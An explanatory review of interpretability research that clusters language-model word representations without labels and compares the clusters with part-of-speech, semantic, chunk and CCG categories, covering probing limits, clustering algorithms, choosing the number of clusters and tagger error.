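# Unsupervised concepts in language-model representations and their match with linguistic categories

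## What is being looked for inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict words from the text around them. Its training text has no labels marking *dogs* as a plural noun or *walked* as a past-tense verb. But the network represents each word as a series of vectors (lists of numbers), and words that behave alike in sentences often end up with similar vectors. Research on unsupervised concepts groups these vectors without using grammatical information, then checks how closely the groups match linguists' categories. This research is part of interpretability, the field that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks.

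A good match between the discovered groups and linguistic categories would suggest that learning to predict words is enough for a network to develop something like a part-of-speech system. A poor match is harder to interpret, since the network might lack the distinction, or its vectors might encode it in a form that the grouping method misses.

### From text to vectors

Most current language models are transformers, which are networks made of a stack of layers with the same design. Most of the cluster studies used BERT, a transformer from Google that Devlin, Chang and colleagues introduced in *BERT* (2018). BERT first splits a text into subwords from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000. Common words usually have their own entry, while rare words are split into several subwords. For example, Llama 3.1, a newer model from Meta, splits *corkscrew* into *c*, *orks* and *crew* (*Decoding silent reading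 from non-invasive EEG*, 2026). BERT then looks up a starting vector for each subword in a table and adds one vector for the subword's position and another for the segment of the input it belongs to.

The vectors then pass through the layers. Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per subword, so the number of vectors stays the same. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention computes a weight for every ordered pair of subwords, and the layer uses these weights to mix information from other positions into each vector. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger version has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers.

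Linguists label whole words, so researchers have to reduce the vectors for a word's pieces to one vector per layer, which is the word's representation at that layer. Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, averaged the pieces, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) does the same with left-to-right models. The EEG study keeps only the last piece, so at the starting layer, where no mixing has happened yet, *crew* alone represents *corkscrew*.

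A word type is a distinct word form, and a word token is one occurrence of it, so *the cat chased the dog* has two tokens of the type *the*. (Engineers also use "token" in a different sense, to mean a subword.) Older methods gave each type a single vector, but a transformer gives each token its own vector, which also depends on the surrounding words, so *bank* gets different vectors in different sentences.

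*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (Wiedemann, Remus and colleagues, 2019) used sentences in which annotators had marked six senses of *bank*, including the building, the sloping land beside a river and a long ridge of earth. It plotted the word's vectors from three models in two dimensions. Most senses were scattered across the plot for Flair, the main senses separated slightly for ELMo, and only BERT's vectors formed clearly separable clusters. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) took a similar approach with 1,000 Wikipedia sentences per word. For *die*, it found a cluster for each of three meanings. One of these clusters contained a gradient that followed the number of people dying.

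But word sense is only one of the things that bring two vectors close together. Wiedemann and colleagues looked at the errors of a method that gives each word the sense of its nearest neighbour. In one error, a soldier takes cover behind a *grass bank*, but the nearest neighbour was a *river bank* with guns along it. The shared military setting seems to have mattered more than the kind of bank. Any method that groups vectors by distance will also mix word sense with other similarities.

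### Both sides, or only the left

BERT's training selects 15% of the subwords and hides most of them, and the network learns to recover the originals from the words on both sides. Decoder models, such as GPT-2, Llama and the models behind today's chatbots, learn to predict the next subword instead, and each position can use only itself and the positions before it.

The difference is large for ambiguous words. Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared the vectors of such words in three decoders. They found the two senses furthest apart in the middle layers and somewhat closer again near the end. In one of their example sentences, *The grizzly bear caught salmon*, the sense of *bear* is already clear from *grizzly*. In another, *The bank of the river was muddy*, *river* comes after *bank*,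 so a decoder computes the vector for *bank* with only *The* before it, whereas BERT can also use *river*.

If two sentences open with the same words, a decoder produces identical vectors for those words, whatever follows. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) points this out and proposes feeding the sentence in twice, so that the second copy of the early words can draw on the whole first copy. Few studies of grammar do this, so clusters that appear in BERT may look different in a decoder, and the BERT results need retesting there.

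In either kind of model a representation mixes several sorts of information, and a recent decomposition gives some idea of the mixture. Houghton, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Was Right*, took words that occur in two grammatical classes, such as *walk* as noun and as verb, and averaged each word's vectors within each class. They then split every average into four parts:

M(walk, verb) = μ + α(walk) + β(verb) + γ(walk, verb)

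Here μ is the overall mean, α is what *walk* keeps in both classes, β is what verbs have in common, and γ is the remainder, which is specific to *walk* as a verb. If word class were simply added to word identity, γ would be zero. But γ was present in all six pre-trained transformers, grew across the layers, and contained information about the class that β did not. So "verb" is partly a shift that all verbs share and partly something that differs from verb to verb. A grouping method may well detect the word before the class.

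### Probes and their limits

The established way to look for grammar in representations is to train a probe, a classifier that predicts a known label. The probe takes the vector of one word token and outputs one label from a fixed list, such as 45 part-of-speech tags. The simplest probe is linear. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, adds a constant to each of the 45 resulting scores, and converts the scores into probabilities. Researchers train the probe on text tagged by people, leave the language model unchanged, and test the probe on unseen sentences. They treat high accuracy as evidence that the vectors encode parts of speech.

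One limit of probing is that it finds only the categories a researcher tests for. A part-of-speech probe, for example, labels the names of ice-hockey teams as proper nouns. If the vectors also separate hockey teams from football teams, the probe's accuracy does not show this. Dalvi and colleagues object that this gives a narrow view of what a model has learned, and that the researcher's choice of categories can bias the interpretation.

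The other limit is that a probe can reach high accuracy on a labelling unrelated to how the representation is organised. As long as the vectors preserve all the information in the input, a sufficiently powerful classifier with enough training data can learn any labelling. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They assigned a random tag to each word type and gave it to every token of that type, regardless of context, so every *dog* in the corpus might be tagged as an adverb. These tags have no linguistic content, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which tag. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

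Hewitt and Liang ran the test on the first layer of ELMo, a model from before BERT that combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left reading of the text:

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real tags but differ widely on the random ones. The large network learns the random tags almost as well as the real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Hewitt and Liang compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

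The same problem affects comparisons between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than on its second (96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0) than on the second (31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to recover from the first layer, and a word's identity is strong evidence of its tag.

Control tasks also have critics. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the model and found that it scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but other experiments in the same paper pointed to the opposite conclusion. The likely fault is the assumption that random labels cannot be present in the representation. This objection seems fair, because a vector that reveals which word it belongs to also fixes that word's random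 tag, so even the linear probe's 71.2% is partly due to the vectors. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different score, based on how compactly one can transmit the labels given the vectors. Even so, a recent survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), still presents selectivity as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

### Finding the groups first

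The alternative is to find the groups first and name them afterwards. This method uses no labels until the groups exist, so a classifier cannot impose them.

The idea is older than transformers. Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, trained small networks on raw text, without grammatical labels, either to predict a word from its neighbours or to predict the neighbours from the word. Each word type received one vector, and similar words had vectors close together. Subtracting the vector for *big* from the vector for *biggest* and adding the vector for *small* gave a result whose nearest word was *smallest*. The paper tested this arithmetic with 10,675 questions on plurals, past tenses, superlatives and other grammatical relations, and 8,869 on meaning, such as capitals and their countries. In one comparison, the network that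 predicted a word from its neighbours answered 64% of the grammatical questions correctly, with only the exact word accepted.

If each word type has only one vector, the noun *walk* and the verb *walk* have the same vector, and clustering cannot separate them. Contextual models solve this by giving each token its own vector, and the clusters that Coenen and colleagues saw for *die* suggested that tokens could be grouped directly. Dalvi and colleagues name two forerunners from 2020. Julian Michael and colleagues extracted latent categories from a classifier trained on a simple yes-or-no task, and Jonathan Mamou and colleagues used geometric measurements to follow linguistic structure through the layers. Dalvi and colleagues clustered BERT's vectors without using any task and had people name the clusters. In *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*, Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues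 (2022) replaced the human annotators with automatic comparison, which let them cover seven models.

Clustering still depends on someone's choice of layer, distance measure and number of groups. It also responds mainly to whatever dominates the distances, so it can miss other information in the representations. Coenen and colleagues found some evidence of this when they trained a linear transformation to bring tokens of the same sense closer together. Their sense classifier improved only slightly on BERT's last layer but much more on earlier ones, which suggests that the earlier layers contained information about word sense that raw distances understated. A missing cluster is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a category. Probing has a different limitation, because a successful probe is weak evidence that the category organises the space. Sajjad and colleagues accordingly describe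 the two approaches as complementary.

### What counts as a concept

Dalvi and colleagues "loosely define" a concept as a group of words connected by a linguistic relation, which may be one of spelling, word form, sentence structure or meaning. Sajjad and colleagues define an encoded concept as a cluster of contextual word representations, whether or not anyone can say what unites it. An encoded concept is a candidate for a concept in the first sense, and becomes one when a person recognises the relation between its words.

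The first definition is already very permissive. Dalvi and colleagues mention three groups that meet it. The first is words that begin with *anti*. Only the first four letters matter, so *antique* belongs as much as *antiwar*. The second is superlative adjectives. Many of them end in *-est*, but spelling is not a reliable test, since it would miss *worst* and include *forest*. The third is the names of ice-hockey teams, which have no label in standard part-of-speech tagsets and can't be identified by spelling. *Flames* and *Stars* are teams in some sentences and ordinary plurals in others, so membership depends on the token and on some knowledge of sport. All three groups count equally as concepts, though a grammar book would list only the second as a category. Anyone who claims that a model "learns concepts" therefore needs to specify which kind.

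The studies follow the same five steps. First, researchers extract vectors from a model. Sajjad and colleagues ran 250,000 news sentences through each model and kept the vectors of about 25,000 word types, with ten occurrences of each, at every layer. Second, researchers group the vectors, which Sajjad and colleagues did by forming 1,000 clusters per layer. Newer work often uses sparse autoencoders for this step, which are small networks that rebuild each vector from a few active units. Third, researchers label the same words with linguistic categories, using automatic taggers for parts of speech and similar classes, and dictionaries for classes of meaning. Fourth, they match a cluster to a category when a large enough share of the cluster's words, often 90%, belongs to that category. Finally, they calculate either the share of clusters that match a category or the share of categories that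 match a cluster.

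## Finding concepts by clustering word representations

A clustering algorithm divides a set of vectors into groups whose members lie close together. Dalvi and colleagues applied one to BERT's word representations, and much of the later work on latent concepts follows their procedure or changes one part of it. The clusters depend on choices researchers make before any comparison with grammar, starting with which words to include.

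### Selecting the words

Dalvi and colleagues started with 2018 news text containing 359 million word tokens. They randomly sampled 250,000 sentences, or about 5 million tokens, which was still far too many for their algorithm. So they discarded words that occurred only once or more than ten times, along with closed-class words such as determiners, prepositions and pronouns. This left about 210,000 tokens.

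They ran the sentences through the case-sensitive version of the smaller, 12-layer BERT model. The sentences still included the discarded words, which could influence the vectors of the words that stayed. After they averaged the vectors for the pieces of each split word, every token had 13 vectors, one from each layer plus the starting vector from below the first layer. They then clustered the vectors at each of these 13 levels separately into 1,000 groups. Cluster 17 at layer 3 therefore has no particular connection with cluster 17 at layer 4, and researchers can compare layers only through the words in the clusters or the labels attached to them.

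Sajjad and colleagues used the same amount of news text but filtered it differently. They discarded words that occurred fewer than ten times and kept at most ten occurrences of every other word. This gave 25,000 word types with ten contexts each, or about 250,000 vectors, which is close to the earlier study's total, but the vocabulary is very different. Taken literally, the earlier study's filter keeps words that occur two to ten times and this one keeps words that occur at least ten times, so on the same sentences only words with exactly ten occurrences could pass both.

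This could have made the two studies hard to compare, so Sajjad and colleagues repeated their analysis on words that occur two to ten times. The patterns across the layers were largely similar. The slight differences were in the matches with WordNet (a dictionary that groups words by meaning) and LIWC (a set of word lists from psychology). They attributed these differences to the many proper nouns among the rarer words.

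Filtering has a larger effect on how many categories the clusters can match. Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani (2024), in *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models*, measured this on layer 20 of Llama-2-7B, a decoder model. They removed every word that occurred fewer than 5 or more than 1,000 times, which halved the data. The share of part-of-speech tags that matched at least one cluster fell from 55.6% to 28.9%. They conclude that filtering to reduce the size of the data can remove much of the linguistic structure.

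The filter itself probably causes part of that drop. The most frequent words in English are mostly determiners, prepositions, pronouns and conjunctions, and if a filter removes every word with a given tag, no cluster can match that tag. The first BERT study also left out closed-class words, so it could not have found a cluster of determiners.

### Merging clusters with Ward's criterion

Both BERT-era studies used agglomerative clustering. Each token starts as its own cluster, and the algorithm merges two clusters at a time until K remain, a number the researcher sets in advance. Going from 210,000 tokens to 1,000 clusters takes 209,000 merges.

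To decide which two clusters to merge, the studies used a rule that the statistician Joe Ward proposed. For each cluster, one can add up the squared distances between its members and its mean, which measures how spread out the cluster is. A merger always increases the total of these sums or leaves it the same. Ward's criterion picks the pair of clusters whose merger increases it least. For clusters of n₁ and n₂ tokens with means m₁ and m₂, the increase is:

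cost = n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂) × ‖m₁ − m₂‖²

The last factor is the squared Euclidean distance between the means, that is, the sum of the squared differences over all the coordinates.

For example, four points on a line at 0, 1, 5 and 7 start as four one-member clusters, so the first factor is 1/2 for every pair. Merging 0 and 1 would increase the sum of squared distances from cluster means by 1/2 × 1² = 0.5. The increase would be 1/2 × 2² = 2 for 5 and 7, and 1/2 × 4² = 8 for 1 and 5. The algorithm therefore merges 0 and 1, whose mean is 0.5. Adding 5 to this cluster would give an increase of 2/3 × 4.5² = 13.5, so the algorithm next merges 5 and 7, for an increase of 2. Merging the two remaining clusters, with means 0.5 and 6, gives an increase of 4/4 × 5.5² = 30.25. The increases from the three merges add up to 32.75, which is the sum of squared distances of all four points from their overall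 mean of 3.25.

The first factor in the formula penalizes merging large clusters. It is 1/2 for two single tokens and 50 for two clusters of 100 tokens, so at the same distance the formula gives a value 100 times as large for the second merger. Ward's criterion therefore tends to absorb small clusters first and to produce compact groups. Single linkage instead merges the two clusters that contain the closest pair of points, so a few stray tokens can join two groups into one long chain. Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs of points. Dalvi and colleagues considered both alternatives as ways to save memory, but warn that each depends on assumptions about the structure of the space and the noise in the data.

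The algorithm never undoes a merger, so the sequence of mergers forms a tree, and stopping at K clusters cuts the tree at one height. In BERT's last layer, one cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages (*9.6%*) and another contained decimals used for sums of money (*9.6 billion Euros*). The two were siblings, meaning that the next merger for both would have joined them into a cluster of decimal numbers. Annotators looked at 187 pairs of siblings and judged that 142 (76%) would make a meaningful group when combined. This suggests that the tree often reflects a real hierarchy above the chosen cut.

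### Choosing the number of clusters

Since the researcher sets K, one would like the data to indicate a good value. Sajjad and colleagues tried two standard methods.

The elbow method plots the total spread within clusters against the number of clusters, K. The spread always falls as K rises because smaller clusters are tighter. If the data contain natural groups, the spread should fall steeply until K reaches the number of groups and slowly afterwards, so the researcher looks for the bend in the curve.

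The silhouette score measures how much closer a point is to its own cluster than to the nearest other cluster. If a is the point's average distance to the other members of its cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster, the score is (b − a) divided by the larger of the two. For the point at 0, with two clusters, a is 1 and b is 6, so the score is 5/6. A point that is alone in its cluster scores 0 by convention. The researcher averages the scores over all points and picks the K with the highest average.

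On the four points, both methods indicate two clusters:

| K | Clusters | Total spread within clusters | Average silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {0, 1, 5, 7} | 32.75 | – |
| 2 | {0, 1}, {5, 7} | 2.5 | 0.72 |
| 3 | {0, 1}, {5}, {7} | 0.5 | 0.39 |
| 4 | {0}, {1}, {5}, {7} | 0 | – |

The two methods gave very different values of K for the language-model vectors. The spread kept falling as K rose, with no bend in the elbow curve, which favoured many clusters of fewer than five words. Clusters that small also inflate the match with grammar. The silhouette score was highest at 10 clusters, too few to separate even the main parts of speech from the other things the vectors encode.

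Sajjad and colleagues tried 200 to 1,600 clusters in steps of 200 and chose 1,000 by inspection. Dalvi and colleagues had chosen the same number to avoid having many clusters with fewer than five word types or more than 1,000 tokens. Sajjad and colleagues concede that 1,000 may not be the best number, but they found largely the same trends across layers with 600 clusters.

That check supports the trends, but it doesn't show that the space contains 1,000 groups, or 600. The sibling clusters suggest that the vectors form groups within groups, which would explain the lack of a bend, since a hierarchy has no single correct level. At one K the decimal numbers form one cluster, and at a higher K they form two. Any count of clusters, or share that match a category, therefore applies only to the K the researchers used.

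### The cost of comparing every pair

About 23 of every 24 tokens are discarded because clustering them all would take too much memory. To choose which clusters to merge, the usual implementation of agglomerative clustering stores the distance between every two tokens. For 200,000 tokens, there are about 20 billion pairs, and one copy of their distances takes 160 GB at eight bytes each. Dalvi and colleagues put the total for 200,000 vectors at about 400 GB. The vectors themselves take only about 0.6 GB, with 768 numbers each at four bytes per number. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of tokens, so doubling the tokens quadruples the memory needed.

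Shortening the vectors would not help much with this, because the table of distances is the same size however long the vectors are. Sajjad and colleagues also rejected principal component analysis, the usual way to shorten them, because it can lose information and they wanted to keep the model's original space.

Ward's criterion doesn't strictly need the table. The merge cost depends only on the sizes and means of the two clusters, so a program can recompute it as needed. The nearest-neighbour chain algorithm can find the same tree this way, using memory proportional to the number of tokens. Its running time still grows with the square of that number, so it would raise the limit on how many tokens can be clustered but not remove it.

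### Two cheaper algorithms

Hawasly and colleagues looked for an algorithm that could handle more data, and tested two.

The Leaders algorithm shrinks the data before clustering. It goes through the tokens once, in arbitrary order, and attaches each token to an earlier one if the two are within a distance τ. It then replaces each connected group with its mean. With τ = 1.5, the points 0, 1, 5 and 7 become 0.5, 5 and 7. Agglomerative clustering then runs on these means. The resulting clusters can differ from those found by clustering all the tokens directly, because they depend on τ and the order of the pass. Hawasly and colleagues tried different values of τ until between 220,000 and 250,000 means remained, about as many as would fit in 500 GB of memory.

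K-Means compares tokens with cluster centres rather than with each other. It starts with K provisional centres, assigns every token to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its tokens, and repeats the last two steps until the centres stop moving. Suppose K is 2 and the centres start at 0 and 1. The point 0 is assigned to the first centre, and the points 1, 5 and 7 to the second, which moves to their mean, 4.33. The point 1 is now closer to the first centre, so it is reassigned. The centres move to 0.5 and 6 and then stay there. Ward's criterion gave the same two clusters, which is unsurprising because both methods are designed to keep the total spread within clusters small, Ward's by merging clusters and K-Means by reassigning tokens.

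K-Means can also stop at a clustering that isn't the best one. With K = 3 and centres starting at 0, 1 and 5, it settles on {0}, {1} and {5, 7}, with a total spread of 2, although {0, 1}, {5} and {7} would give 0.5. The standard remedy is to run the algorithm from several starting positions (Hawasly and colleagues used ten) and keep the result with the lowest total spread.

They compared the algorithms on BERT models that they had first fine-tuned on labelled data, so that the categories to look for were known. With K = 600, the part-of-speech data gave these averages over the top three layers:

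| Algorithm | Tokens | Processor time | Peak memory | Time grows with | Memory grows with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerative (Ward) | 245,000 | 13.8 hours | 450 GB | N²(D + log N) | N² |
| Leaders, then agglomerative | 906,000 | 14.2 hours | 421 GB | N² | M² |
| K-Means | 906,000 | 9.0 hours | 13.6 GB | N × K × D × I | N(D + K) |

Here N is the number of tokens, D the length of a vector, M the number of means left after the Leaders pass, and I the number of rounds K-Means needs. The time for Leaders excludes the search for τ, so the full process took longer. The memory needed for agglomerative clustering grows with the square of N, so clustering all 906,000 tokens would have needed about 6,000 GB.

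K-Means handled almost four times as much data as agglomerative clustering with about 3% of the memory, and its clusters matched the linguistic categories at least as well when both algorithms ran on the same data. On that shared data, the median cluster had 319 words with K-Means and 275 with agglomerative clustering. Both methods divided the same words into 600 clusters, so their average cluster size was equal. The lower median therefore means that agglomerative clustering produced more small clusters, balanced by some very large ones. Hawasly and colleagues suggest that its longer tail of sizes may come from its sensitivity to outliers.

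There is also some evidence that K-Means clusters have the wrong shape. When Dalvi and colleagues tried to add new tokens to their finished clusters, assigning each token to the cluster with the nearest mean was inaccurate, and a trained classifier did better. They attribute the inaccuracy to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. K-Means forms its clusters by the same nearest-mean rule, so it can't reproduce the irregular shapes found in BERT with Ward's criterion. Its clusters still match part-of-speech tags well, which suggests that this limitation matters little for broad grammatical classes, at least in fine-tuned models, whose vectors already lean towards those classes.

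### Clustering newer models

The saving in memory made it practical to cluster representations from larger models on more text. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) applied K-Means to three models of program code, including DeepSeekCoder-V2-Lite. Very frequent items are a problem in code too, because *int*, the semicolon and the opening brace form huge, uninformative clusters. Sharma and colleagues dropped every item that occurred more than 15,000 times, which left about 310,000 tokens, and after clustering they discarded any cluster with more than 15,000 members. They too looked for an elbow to choose K, but they found no clear bend at any layer and set K to 350 by hand.

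*Vector Quantized Latent Concepts* (Yu, Garg and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the time and memory that clustering methods need on a recent model. Yu and colleagues clustered the last-layer vectors that Qwen2.5-3B, a decoder from Alibaba, produced for film reviews, and increased the data from 10,000 to 500,000 tokens. Agglomerative clustering took about 3.5 hours for 100,000 tokens, needed 229 GB of memory for 200,000, and failed on larger samples. K-Means processed all 500,000 in about 7 minutes with 17.5 GB. Dalvi and colleagues gave a much higher figure of 400 GB for agglomerative clustering of 200,000 vectors, so memory use evidently depends on the implementation. The times are not directly comparable with those of Hawasly and colleagues, because Yu and colleagues ran K-Means on graphics processors.

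Their own method replaces the cluster centres with a codebook, a fixed-length list of vectors that a small network learns. An encoder slightly transforms each token's vector, the method replaces the result with the nearest codebook entry, and a decoder tries to rebuild the original vector from that entry alone. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the error, and moves each entry towards the average of the vectors assigned to it. Tokens that share an entry form one latent concept. Because training processes the data in small batches, memory use hardly grows with the number of tokens. The method needs 1.9 GB for 10,000 tokens, and 2.5 GB and about 9 minutes for 500,000.

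Yu and colleagues' results are also less favourable to K-Means than those of Hawasly and colleagues. They asked three language models to rank the concepts from each method by how well they fitted a classifier's output, in 12 combinations of model and task. The codebook ranked best in 8, agglomerative clustering in 3 and K-Means in 1. The tasks were sentiment, toxicity and news topics, so the rankings are little evidence about grammar, but they suggest that the choice of algorithm depends on what the clusters are for.

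Agglomerative clustering has not disappeared. *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (2025) still uses Ward's criterion as a baseline, with 400 clusters and up to 20 contexts for each word. At the other extreme, *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) applies K-Means to almost 3.9 million tokens from 3,000 documents but forms only 64 clusters, which it then combines into 12 larger groups. The studies therefore look at their models with very different magnification:

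| Study | Algorithm | Tokens | K | Average tokens per cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | Ward | 210,000 | 1,000 | 210 |
| Sajjad and colleagues | Ward | 250,000 | 1,000 | 250 |
| Sharma and colleagues | K-Means | 310,000 | 350 | 890 |
| Hawasly and colleagues | K-Means | 906,000 | 600 | 1,500 |
| *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* | K-Means | 3,894,453 | 64 | 61,000 |

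A cluster of 61,000 tokens may correspond to a broad function in text, but it is unlikely to contain only the names of ice-hockey teams. If one study reports broad categories and another reports narrow ones, the difference may come from the number of clusters (K) rather than the models.

### What clustering assumes

All of these algorithms return K clusters whatever the data look like. K-Means with K = 1,000 would divide even a shapeless cloud of points into 1,000 clusters. Finding a cluster is therefore no evidence of a concept, which is why the later steps of naming the clusters and comparing them with known categories are important.

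The algorithms also put each token in exactly one cluster, although a word usually has several properties at once. Dalvi and colleagues describe a hypothetical cluster of German footballers' first names, all at the start of a sentence. They would give it four labels, for German origin, football, first names and sentence position. If the same name occurs in the middle of another sentence, it may fall into a different cluster, and the list of clusters then doesn't show that the two tokens still share the other three properties. The tree helps only where one distinction lies inside another, as with percentages and sums of money among the decimals. It can't represent distinctions that cross, such as tense and meaning in verbs, because it has to split by one of them first. Sparse autoencoders avoid this restriction because they allow several features to be active on the same token.

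The recent study with 64 clusters makes the assignment slightly less strict by giving each example a margin and telling the language model that names the clusters to rely most on examples with high margins. Each token still counts towards only one cluster.

Clustering by Euclidean distance also assumes that the distance reflects how similarly the model treats two vectors. The squared distance between two BERT vectors is a sum of 768 squared differences. If two vectors differ by 1 in 767 coordinates and by 30 in the last, the first 767 coordinates together add 767 to the sum and the last adds 900. A single coordinate with an unusually wide range can thus determine which tokens count as neighbours.

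*Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) reviews earlier findings of such coordinates, including outlier dimensions in BERT and single dimensions in large language models that reach values in the thousands. Its own experiments concern another common measure, cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. Across 19 text encoders, removing the outlier dimensions showed that they caused the gap between cosine similarity and rank-based measures. The experiments compare whole texts, not clusters of words, so they don't show that the BERT clusters are wrong.

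An outlier coordinate's effect on clustering would depend on whether its value varies between tokens. A huge coordinate with the same value for every token cancels out of Euclidean distances but makes all cosine similarities high. If the value varies, it can dominate Euclidean distances too. One remedy is to standardise the vectors, rescaling every coordinate to the same range of variation. Another is to add up absolute differences instead of squared ones. The last coordinate in the example would then contribute 30 out of 797, or less than 4%.

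Neither remedy is obviously right. Removing the outlier dimensions from BERT damages the model, so it evidently relies on them, and a measure that reduces their influence could hide information the model uses. The best measure may also change with depth. *Latent Cluster Analysis for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which clusters the internal vectors of a model that turns images and commands into robot movements, notes that the vectors change from layer to layer, so no single distance measure suits all of them. The BERT-era studies used squared Euclidean distance at every layer, so part of any difference between low-layer and high-layer clusters could come from how well that measure fits each layer.

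## Deciding whether a cluster matches a linguistic category

A cluster matches a linguistic category if nearly all its words belong to that category. How many clusters match depends on which categories researchers use, how accurate the labels are, and how they calculate the share of words in the category.

### The categories

Most of the grammatical categories come from four tagsets that label a word by its role in a particular sentence. In the phrase *in the US*, for example, the three words would get these labels:

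| Tagset | Number of tags | *in* | *the* | *US* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn Treebank parts of speech | 48 | preposition (IN) | determiner (DT) | singular proper noun (NNP) |
| Semantic tags | 73 | relation (REL) | definite (DEF) | geopolitical entity (GPE) |
| Phrase chunks | 22 | first word of a prepositional phrase (B-PP) | first word of a noun phrase (B-NP) | later word of a noun phrase (I-NP) |
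| CCG supertags | 1,272 | PP/NP | NP/N | N |

The Penn Treebank, a collection of English text with grammatical annotation, uses 36 tags for words and 12 for punctuation and symbols. The word tags are fairly narrow. Verbs alone have six, so *walk*, *walked* and *walking* get different tags, and a cluster that mixes these forms matches none of the six.

The semantic tags describe what a word contributes to the meaning of its sentence. They separate some words that share a part of speech. The adjective *red* gets a tag for colours, while *former* and *fake* get a tag for adjectives that mean the noun doesn't apply (a fake passport is not a passport). The tags also group words across parts of speech. The verb in *to walk* and the noun *destruction* both get the tag for untensed simple events.

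Phrase chunks are short, non-overlapping phrases. There are 11 types, and each has one tag for the first word and another for later words, making 22 tags. A cluster that matches B-NP contains words that begin noun phrases, whatever their part of speech.

CCG stands for combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's tag specifies what the word combines with and what the result is. The tag PP/NP means that *in* takes a noun phrase (NP) on its right and forms a prepositional phrase (PP). The word *the* takes a noun (N) on its right and forms a noun phrase. So *the* combines with *US* first, and *in* then combines with *the US*. A backslash means that the phrase to combine with is on the left. In *a city in the US*, the prepositional phrase modifies *a city*, so *in* gets the tag (NP\NP)/NP, which means that it takes one noun phrase on the right and the result attaches to another on the left.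 The same preposition needs a different tag for each construction, which helps explain why there are 1,272 tags. A cluster containing every use of *in* would match the part-of-speech tag for prepositions but probably no CCG tag.

The studies also used two sets of word lists. WordNet sorts nouns into 26 broad classes, such as food, plants and artefacts, and also has classes for verbs, adjectives and adverbs. LIWC groups words by psychological themes such as emotion, work, space and cause.

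Finally, a cluster can match a surface property: capital letters, prefixes, suffixes, position at the start or end of a sentence, or a shared letter sequence. Some suffixes have a grammatical function, such as *-ful*, which turns a noun into an adjective, but a cluster can also match a letter sequence that has none, such as *ome*. Once a cluster has formed, Dalvi and colleagues choose the sequence of two or more letters that occurs in the most words of the cluster, taking the longest if there is a tie. This makes a match easier to find than with a fixed list of 48 tags, because the sequence is chosen from many possible ones to fit the cluster.

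A cluster can match several categories if they come from different lists. A cluster of *greatest*, *smallest* and *fastest* matches both the suffix *-est* and the tag for superlative adjectives. If a tagset gives each token only one tag, at most one of its tags can cover more than half of a cluster.

### Labelling the text

Annotating millions of words by hand would take too long, so Sajjad and colleagues trained a tagger for each of the four tagsets. Each tagger is a BERT-based classifier that learns from text with correct labels and then labels the news sentences. On held-out sentences from the annotated data, the taggers had these accuracies:

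| Tagset | Training sentences | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 36,557 | 96.69 |
| Semantic tags | 36,928 | 96.22 |
| Phrase chunks | 8,881 | 96.91 |
| CCG supertags | 39,101 | 94.90 |

WordNet and LIWC need no tagger, because a program can look up each word directly. But the lookup ignores context, so every occurrence of *bank* gets the same labels. If a model separates river banks from financial banks, these labels can't show that the separation is correct. Using them favours clusters that group words regardless of context.

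Tagger errors matter because the threshold for a match, θ, is so close to the taggers' accuracy. θ is the share of a cluster's words that must carry the label. Both BERT-era studies set it to 0.90. *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models* (Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues, 2022) sets it to 0.95, which it describes as a tight threshold, and reports consistent patterns at lower and higher values.

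Suppose a cluster contains 20 tokens that all truly have the same part of speech, and the tagger makes independent errors on 3.31% of tokens. At θ = 0.90, the cluster still matches with two wrong labels, and the chance of three or more is about 3%. At θ = 0.95, it can have only one wrong label, and the chance of failing to match rises to 14%. For CCG tags, with an error rate of 5.1%, the chance of failure is 8% at θ = 0.90 and 27% at θ = 0.95. A cluster of 19 or fewer tokens can't have any wrong labels at θ = 0.95, since 18 out of 19 is only 94.7%.

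In a larger cluster, the share of correct labels tends to be closer to the tagger's overall accuracy. This is reassuring at θ = 0.90 but not at 0.95, where a large cluster with uniform grammar would usually fail to match if the CCG tagger were 94.90% accurate. The CCG tagger of Durrani and colleagues has an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 95.24. If we treat this as accuracy, a uniform cluster of 250 tokens would match only slightly more than half the time. Low match rates for CCG tags therefore partly reflect tagger errors.

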